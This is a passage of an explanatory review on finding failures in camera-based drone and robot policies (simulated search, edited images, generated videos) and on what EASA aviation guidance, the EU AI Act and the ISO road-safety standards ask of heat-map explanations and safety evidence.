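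An annual competition compares programs that search for failures in a drone that avoids obstacles. According to *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026), each program places boxes in an area of 70 × 40 metres, and its score depends on how close the drone comes to them and how varied the tests are. Variety matters because an engineer learns little from repeats of the same near-collision. The drone uses a camera, but *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) describes the drone's planner as a conventional algorithm, so the competition does not test a learned policy. One simulated flight can take several minutes, so that paper's program uses a crude path simulator to choose which tests to run.

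### Searching with edited and generated images

Many robots have no good simulator of the place where they will work. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) instead edited ordinary camera images of a robot arm's table, for example by changing the lighting or adding a person. They measured how far the policy's internal values for each edited image were from its values for familiar images, and flagged the image if the distance was too large. They used the share of unflagged images as the predicted success rate. They set the distance threshold so that the prediction matched the arm's actual success rate under normal conditions, about 65%.

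They then tested two policies under twelve changed conditions, in more than 500 trials on the real robot. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The method ranked the conditions fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7. It correctly predicted that changing the table's height by a few centimetres would do far more harm than a person standing nearby. The height change cut the success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made little difference. Majumdar and colleagues remark that someone might plausibly have guessed the opposite, but they did not test this.

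An error of 19 points is too large for a release decision, but the ranking is useful for deciding what to test or train on next. The researchers collected new training data under the three conditions where one policy was predicted to do worst, and its success rates there rose two- to sevenfold. The edited images had faults, including shadows that did not change with the lighting and added objects that did not match between the robot's two camera views. The method also can't detect changes that don't affect the image, such as a heavier object.

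Other groups generate whole videos of what a robot would see. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!" led a simulated arm to touch a person's hand. Experiments with real props reproduced the unsafe behaviour predicted in the videos. *StressDream* (2026) steers driving and robot videos towards failures described in words, because ordinary generated videos may not contain them.

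Such a video can suggest a test, but it is a poor source of explanations. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared how policies fail in seven of these video-predicting models with how they fail in a reference environment. Even when the success rates agreed, the policies could make different kinds of mistakes or fail at different stages of a task. An engineer who diagnosed a fault from a generated video might be explaining the video model's mistake instead of the policy's.

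### Against inspection alone

None of these studies measured how many of the same failures people would have found by looking at pictures, without a search. The closest comparison is in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), which slightly changes the shapes of objects until a robot can no longer handle them. In the grasping tests, an AI model that chose where to deform the objects caused severe failures in fewer rounds than manual selection did. This compares two ways of choosing tests, both of which used a simulator to check whether the robot failed.

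TaxiNet would be a good policy for the missing comparison. Researchers could give engineers the camera images and heat maps for one runway, allow them the 6.5 hours the search took, and ask them to mark the places and headings from which the aircraft would leave the runway. The tube would supply an answer for every state on the grid, so the researchers could count the failures the engineers missed and the safe states they marked as dangerous.

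## What aviation and road-safety rules ask of explanations

Until somebody runs that comparison, the people who approve aircraft and cars have to judge how much an explanation is worth. They often do so as part of a safety case, which consists of a claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use, evidence for that claim, and an argument that connects the two. The argument needs as much scrutiny as the evidence, because a good picture or test may support a different claim from the one being made.

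### A drone that lands on a pad

Suppose a company wants to deliver parcels with a drone whose policy uses camera images to land it on a marked pad. The company states that the drone is for use in daylight and light wind, with nobody near the pad. It claims that at most one landing in 10,000 ends off the pad, and it supports this with several smaller claims.

| Claim | What a picture can contribute | What else the claim needs |
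|---|---|---|
| The policy steers by the pad | A heat map that is bright on the pad suggests it | Flights in which testers move the pad |
| The motors stop only within 10 cm of the pad | The decoded height, if a program uses it to switch off the motors | The decoder's measured errors, including those in bad landings |
| An alarm interrupts the landing when failure is likely | A heat map can supply the score behind the alarm | The share of bad landings it catches, and its false alarms per hour |
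| At most one landing in 10,000 ends off the pad | Nothing | A count of landings and failures under the stated conditions |

The last claim is the most expensive to support. If the drone makes n independent landings without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, where

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or roughly n = 3/p

For a rate of one in 10,000, that means about 30,000 landings without a failure. The company would have to simulate most of them, so the case would also have to claim that the policy fails about as often in the simulator as in real landings.

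Good heat maps could reduce that number only if studies of many policies had linked them to low failure rates, and there seems to be no such evidence for drones. A bad map is more useful to the company. If its brightest spot is a garden chair beside the pad, the engineers should remove the chair and fly again. A good map is a weaker reason to approve the drone than a bad map is to retest it, since people who inspect heat maps can still approve a faulty network.

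### What the European guidance asks for

In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper is guidance and is not binding by itself. It contains 19 objectives for explanations and, for many of them, describes a way to comply that EASA expects to accept.

Developers should list everyone besides the end users who needs explanations, such as engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, and work out what each one needs. The explanations should at least help to connect inputs with outputs, detect bias that remains in the model, and check that it has no unintended behaviour. Developers then choose and document their methods. For convolutional networks, EASA mentions visualising the filters and showing the images that activate the network most. For single outputs, it mentions saliency maps (its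 term for heat maps) and displays of activations.

EASA names visual methods in its guidance but calls the list illustrative. None of the explanation objectives requires a heat map or sets a minimum score. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that regulators still give no guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives.

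Developers also cannot offer pictures instead of tests. EASA sets separate objectives for what it calls learning assurance, which covers the model's data, training and testing. Developers must test the trained model on separate data, check its robustness in adverse conditions and quantify bounds on its performance on new inputs. EASA treats learning assurance as a prerequisite for explainability, which it calls "impractical" otherwise. It also asks for explanations because it accepts that learning assurance may leave the inner workings of a complex network obscure.

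Some of EASA's explanation objectives concern run-time monitors. The system should indicate how confident it is in its output and check that its inputs stay within the conditions it was designed for. These objectives set no limit on how many failures a monitor may miss or how many false alarms it may raise, although monitors differ widely in both.

EASA (2026) presented a more recent paper to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, which includes the principle that an organisation relying on an AI-based tool in a safety-related activity without independently verifying its output should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. A learned decoder that produces pictures could well count as such a tool. An engineer who wants to cite its estimates would then have to show how accurate they are, preferably including their accuracy shortly before a crash.

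### Investigators and operators

EASA wants recordings that let investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident. Recording should start no later than the system does, and an aircraft should store the data in memory that survives a crash. Operators should have enough data from everyday flights to detect unexpected behaviour and follow trends. Manufacturers should use such data to check, for example, whether inputs in service are drifting from the conditions they assumed.

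For a camera policy, the inputs include the images. Without compression, the Crazyflie's grey frames of 64 × 64 pixels would take up about 740 megabytes per hour, which fits on a memory card. A full-HD colour camera at 25 frames per second would produce about 560 gigabytes per hour, also uncompressed. If the images, the other sensor readings and the network's weights survive, an engineer can compute any heat map after the accident, so the drone doesn't need to compute one in flight. For a policy with memory, the engineer also needs its internal state at the start of the recording.

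End users, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, should get clear, well-timed explanations that let them judge whether the system's decision is appropriate. A heat map is poorly suited to judging a decision, since it can highlight the right gate even when the drone turns much too hard. EASA sees no benefit in giving users an explanation in real time when the situation is time-critical.

Developers must also ensure that explanations for end users are valid. This objective is the closest the guidance comes to distinguishing a faithful picture from a plausible one, but EASA suggests no way to meet it. Developers could reasonably start with a randomisation test or an experiment with moved objects.

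A fully autonomous drone has no end user to receive explanations, but EASA still expects the explainability objectives for developers and investigators to apply at every level of automation.

### Landing guidance as a worked example

The clearest published use of heat maps as assurance evidence for a camera-based flight function seems to involve a landing aid from the Swiss company Daedalean. A convolutional network finds the runway corners in the camera image, and the system uses them to estimate the aircraft's position. EASA's guidance includes the system as an example of how to meet its objectives and refers to an earlier report for details.

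The developers used heat maps to study the network's robustness and to see which parts of an image most affected its output. They wanted to know whether the network relied on markings found only on certain runways, or on nearby objects. TaxiNet's trouble with the side marking was this kind of fault. In its discussion of these objectives, EASA does not mention any fault that the landing aid's maps revealed, any threshold they had to meet or any test of their faithfulness.

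Most of the evidence came from other work. Separate groups prepared the training and test data, and the developers had no access to the test data until the end. The developers measured performance on familiar and unfamiliar runways and set requirements for the network's errors over sequences of frames. They also calculated how those errors would affect the estimated position. The system disables its outputs if an image is unlike the training data or if its uncertainty is high.

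The prototype's cockpit display shows an enlarged view of the runway with the detected corners marked on it. This is better evidence than a heat map because the guidance depends on those corners. A pilot who sees one of them marked on the grass has good reason to distrust the guidance. In *SkyDreamer*, by contrast, the motor commands don't depend on the decoded position. An end-to-end policy has no corners to display unless its designers make the command depend on them. The display is useful only if the pilot has time to look at it.

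None of this is an approval. EASA describes its examples as partial applications of the guidance, and the landing aid's flight tests used uncertified hardware.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a second project by EASA and Daedalean, on a network that detects other aircraft in camera images. One aim was to find out whether explanation methods could fill any gaps in learning assurance. The report includes a disclaimer that it creates no expectations about future certification.

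Guillaume Soudain, the head of EASA's AI programme, said that an AI-based traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. There seems to be no public confirmation that it was, nor any published approval of a camera-based flight function that cites heat maps as evidence. Both Daedalean systems output something a tester can measure directly, such as the position of a runway corner, rather than turning images straight into commands.

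### Guidance, proposals and binding law

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance, published March 2024 | Machine learning that assists people or works with them |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance, published June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | Proposal, published November 2025 | General specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation |
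| Second proposal | Planned | Applies the general specifications to particular fields of aviation |
| EU AI Act, through the EU's aviation regulation | Binding law | What the European Commission must take into account when it writes aviation rules on AI |

The comment period for the 2025 proposal closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments, and EASA does not appear to have adopted the proposal since. EASA (2026) accepted comments on the draft of Issue 03 until 12 August.

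The draft matters for drones because Issue 02 leaves out many of the policies that researchers fly. Issue 02 does not cover reinforcement learning, which Romero and colleagues used to train their racing drone, or systems more automated than those that work under human oversight. EASA classes a delivery operation as advanced automation if one person on the ground looks after several drones and steps in only when necessary. According to EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742*, the agency is basing its rulemaking on Issue 02 but intends to amend the EU's drone regulations along with those for crewed aircraft.

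Guidance can become binding for a single product. When existing rules don't cover a new technology, EASA can set special conditions that the applicant must meet to get a particular design certified. EASA reports that it is already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects in this way.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. Developers must also test these systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they define beforehand. The Act does not specify a visual method or a particular threshold. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must now take these requirements into account when it makes rules for AI safety components under seven more articles of the aviation regulation. This duty affects drone manufacturers only through the resulting rules.

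### What the road standards ask instead

The road-vehicle standards start from hazards rather than from the people who need explanations. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work while its software fails to recognise a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard calls this weakness a functional insufficiency and the circumstances that expose it a triggering condition. For TaxiNet, the side marking in daylight would be a triggering condition.

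Developers have to look for these conditions, estimate the risk, and improve the function or restrict its use. They test the car in scenarios known to be hazardous. They also have to show that the remaining risk from scenarios nobody has thought of is acceptably low, usually with long test drives and large numbers of simulated ones. The standard has no universal pass mark, so the developer sets and justifies the acceptance criterion, for instance that the car causes no more collisions per hour than careful human drivers.

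ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this approach to components that use AI. To follow it, developers have to provide an assurance argument, which is a safety case for the AI component. They have to derive the component's safety requirements from those of the vehicle, show that the training and test data suit the intended use, test the trained model and monitor it after release. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Both documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, and neither was written for aircraft.

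In this process, heat maps can help engineers find or explain triggering conditions. Suppose 2% of a car's encounters with pedestrians happen against a low sun, and the car misses one pedestrian in 1,000 under those conditions. Low sun then accounts for two misses in every 100,000 encounters. A heat map might show that the glare draws the network's response away from the pedestrian, which could help an engineer fix the fault. But the engineer needs test data to calculate that rate, and more test data to show that the fix has reduced it.
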